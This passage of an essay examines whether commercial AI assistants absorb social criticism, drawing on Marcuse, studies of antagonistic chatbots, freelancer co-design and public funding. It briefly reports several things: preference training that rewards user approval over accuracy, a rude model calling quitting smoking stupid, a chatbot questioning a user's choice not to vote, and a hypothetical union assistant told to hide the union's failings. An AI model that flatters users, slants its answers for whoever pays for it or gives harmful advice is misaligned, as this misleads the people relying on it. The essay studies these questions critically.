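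Both emails are complaints, so the experiment is closer to the nurse's situation than most. But a model graded them with a marking scheme from an English-language test. That scheme was not designed to measure whether the property manager would do anything about the noise.

Companies can avoid annoying anyone by making bluntness optional. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, it let users choose among several personalities, including a sarcastic one called Cynic. But sarcasm changes the tone of a reply without changing its subject, and users have to choose it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such options are unlikely to be enough on their own, since 54.6% of their participants chose the agreeable assistant after trying all three assistants. Optional bluntness should survive competition, but it doesn't change the assistant for users who don't choose it.

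The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some reason to think that companies could make their default assistants more challenging. About 16% of the people who had an assistant dropped out, and the rate was not significantly different for those with the challenging one. Participants were paid, including a bonus for finishing, so the trial provides little evidence about paying customers. But it suggests that people will put up with a challenging assistant when they have another reason to come back, such as its being the best at helping with their tax forms.

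### Assistants that pick a fight

Some designers have proposed going much further than frankness. In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) consider assistants that are disagreeable, rude, interrupting or confrontational, and ask when these might help people. They distinguish between opposing a person in a contest, arguing against her beliefs, and attacking her character or appearance. They suggest that such treatment could build resilience, strengthen ideas or make people reflect.

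The researchers first tried rude models on themselves. One of them told a model about a personal difficulty and got a flippant reply that there were better things to do. The reply worked, in that the researcher put down the phone and got on with something else. Ordinary GPT-4 had offered sympathy and a list of suggestions, which led to a longer conversation and no relief. A company that counts daily users would have reason to prefer the longer conversation. Rude models could also show bad judgement, and another one told a researcher that quitting smoking was a stupid idea.

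Cai and colleagues then held a two-hour workshop in which 17 people, mostly with a background in computing, invented antagonistic products. One team proposed an assistant called Holmes.ai, which would scold users who were about to spend too much on Uber Eats. Another proposed smart glasses that would make cutting remarks about the wearer's clothes, speech and posture until the wearer seemed to belong to a higher social class. The glasses would be very rude to the wearer but would accept the class system. A third idea, a program that plays hostile relatives so that young gay people can practise coming out, is more sympathetic, but it too prepares users for other people's prejudice without challenging it.

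Cai and colleagues noticed that most of the benefits people imagined were for individuals. They attribute this partly to the limits of a short workshop and partly to a Western habit of designing for individuals. They don't rule out political versions. They acknowledge that they have no controlled evidence that antagonism helps anyone.

*Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of different styles of chatbot feedback, suggests how users might react to a chatbot that challenged their politics. Some users found the study's challenging chatbot rude or "snarky", and one felt it was not doing what it had been asked to do. Another said "it was strange they were questioning my decision not to vote". Here the chatbot had moved from private conduct to politics, but on behalf of an established institution. Marcuse had little faith in voting and might have agreed with the user.

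### Tools designed with workers

If formal bias comes from designing for one person at a time, people who work together might design something better. *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* tested part of this idea, drawing on Marcuse and Feenberg. The researchers recruited 27 freelance programmers, designers, writers and assistants through Upwork, an online marketplace. In seven video sessions, the freelancers criticised existing AI tools, imagined better ones and planned how to get them. They used an image generator to picture their ideas and kept discussing them online for three months.

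Some freelancers' complaints fit the absorption thesis more closely than most laboratory results. One freelancer hoped AI would help with problems that freelancers share, but found its answers "very generic". Another preferred to ask on Reddit because people there had faced the same problems. These are only individual accounts, but in them the assistant is least useful when people want to act together.

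The freelancers wanted "auxiliary AI", the study's term for AI that stays in the background while a human coordinator keeps the team on course. The researchers interpret this as resistance to technological rationality. They recommend building in "productive friction", for example by slowing down automatic suggestions so that the team has to discuss them.

That interpretation fits only some of the wishes. One participant wanted colleagues to ask the AI their questions about a project, so that nobody would have to stop working to answer. This saves time by removing a conversation between colleagues, which is the replacement that worried Habermas. The freelancers seem to have wanted tools that were both efficient and under their control, and they may have seen no conflict between the two.

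Nobody has shown that such a tool would criticise institutions more, because the researchers collected designs and opinions and did not test a finished product. None of their participants was a strong sceptic of AI, either. But co-design could change who decides what an assistant is for, and that may matter more than how it talks to users. Freelancers who controlled their own tool could have it compare the fees that different marketplaces charge, or collect complaints about closed accounts. An online marketplace would have little reason to pay for this, but a cooperative or an association of freelancers might, if its members could afford it.

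### Assistants without customers

Public or charitable funding would remove the commercial motive, and some models are already funded this way. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, developed OLMo 2, the open model in which Ariel and Laban compared the stages of training.

OLMo 2 also went through preference training. Its makers had no subscriptions to protect, but they wanted a model that people would find helpful, and comparing answers is a convenient way to get one. Removing the profit motive therefore doesn't remove the training that premises 2 and 3 are about, though it does remove a reason to keep rewarding approval once someone has shown that doing so causes harm.

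Public funding also brings pressures. A government that runs the nurse's hospital may be reluctant to fund an assistant that raises questions about shifts there, so the assistant would need the kind of legal independence that some public broadcasters have. It would still have to compete for attention, if not for income, because even a scrupulous assistant would do little for public criticism if few people used it. No published experiment seems to have compared how often public and commercial models raise social criticism unprompted, though open models would make one fairly easy to run.

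### Who pays for frankness?

Many customers have commercial reasons to pay for an assistant that points out mistakes. A law firm that uses an assistant to check contracts loses money when the assistant praises a faulty clause. The partner who pays for the assistant is usually not the junior lawyer whose draft it corrects, so the junior lawyer's hurt feelings matter less to the sale. Programmers who want to find the errors in their code have a similar reason to pay for criticism. Companies that sell to such buyers therefore have a reason to reward accuracy even when it lowers users' approval.

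The evidence from actual use is small but encouraging. One member of Cai's team regularly uses a system called Debbie Downer, which harshly criticises every idea, and reports better brainstorming. The team also asked GPT-4 to attack a draft of their own paper. The resulting critique was that they had neglected ethics and lacked evidence for the benefits they described. They were defensive at first, but then revised the paper. In this case a general-purpose commercial model gave its users severe and useful criticism, though only because they asked for it.

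These buyers, however, mostly want frankness about means. A firm drafting an eviction notice wants to know whether the notice will stand up in court, and doesn't want to pay for an opinion on whether the eviction is just. Professional buyers don't always want accuracy, either, and may prefer a flattering judgement when somebody else will rely on it. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

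Some organisations do want judgements about institutions. A nurses' union could rent a commercial model and instruct it to bring up staffing levels, the employment contract and the local union representative whenever a member asks about her shifts. The model's developer would earn as much from the union's questions as from the hospital's. If this worked, it would contradict premise 5 without changing who owns the technology.

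Such an assistant would reach only people who already belong to an organization. The union might also instruct it to say little about the union's own failings, as Veblen's remark about the American Federation of Labor would lead us to expect. But the example suggests that the commercial obstacle is narrower than premise 5 implies. It mostly affects the assistant that a company sells to everybody under one set of default instructions, though that is the one most people use.

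### Criticism as a product

If a company offered its users a critical mode for £5 more a month, a follower of Marcuse could call this absorption in its purest form, since the company would be earning money from attacks on the society it profits from. The usual safeguards might make the problem worse. Cai and colleagues recommend that people opt in to antagonism, adjust its strength and have an emergency stop like a safeword, and they think the benefits may come from the user's being in control. These controls are sensible protection against insults, but social criticism is much less demanding when a person can switch it off as soon as it becomes uncomfortable.

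A challenging assistant may also become entertainment. Cai and colleagues see humour as a way to get people to accept unwelcome messages, but a participant in *Polite But Boring?* said that the challenging chatbot was "more like a comedic routine than anything" and did not take it seriously. This reaction resembles the absorption of critique that Marcuse described.

Criticism can be sold without being absorbed. *One-Dimensional Man* was for sale, and some of its readers still acted on it. There is reason to suspect that a paid critical mode absorbs critique if it leaves its users no more likely to do anything about what it criticises.

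A subscriber could make a rough check herself by seeing whether the mode, without prompting, ever criticises the company that sells it as readily as it criticises her hospital. She could also check whether it ever suggests that she close the app and ask the nurse on the next shift whether she has the same trouble. A company could easily build in either behaviour. The suggestion to talk to a colleague would answer both Habermas's objection and Marcuse's, though the company might lose the rest of that evening's conversation.
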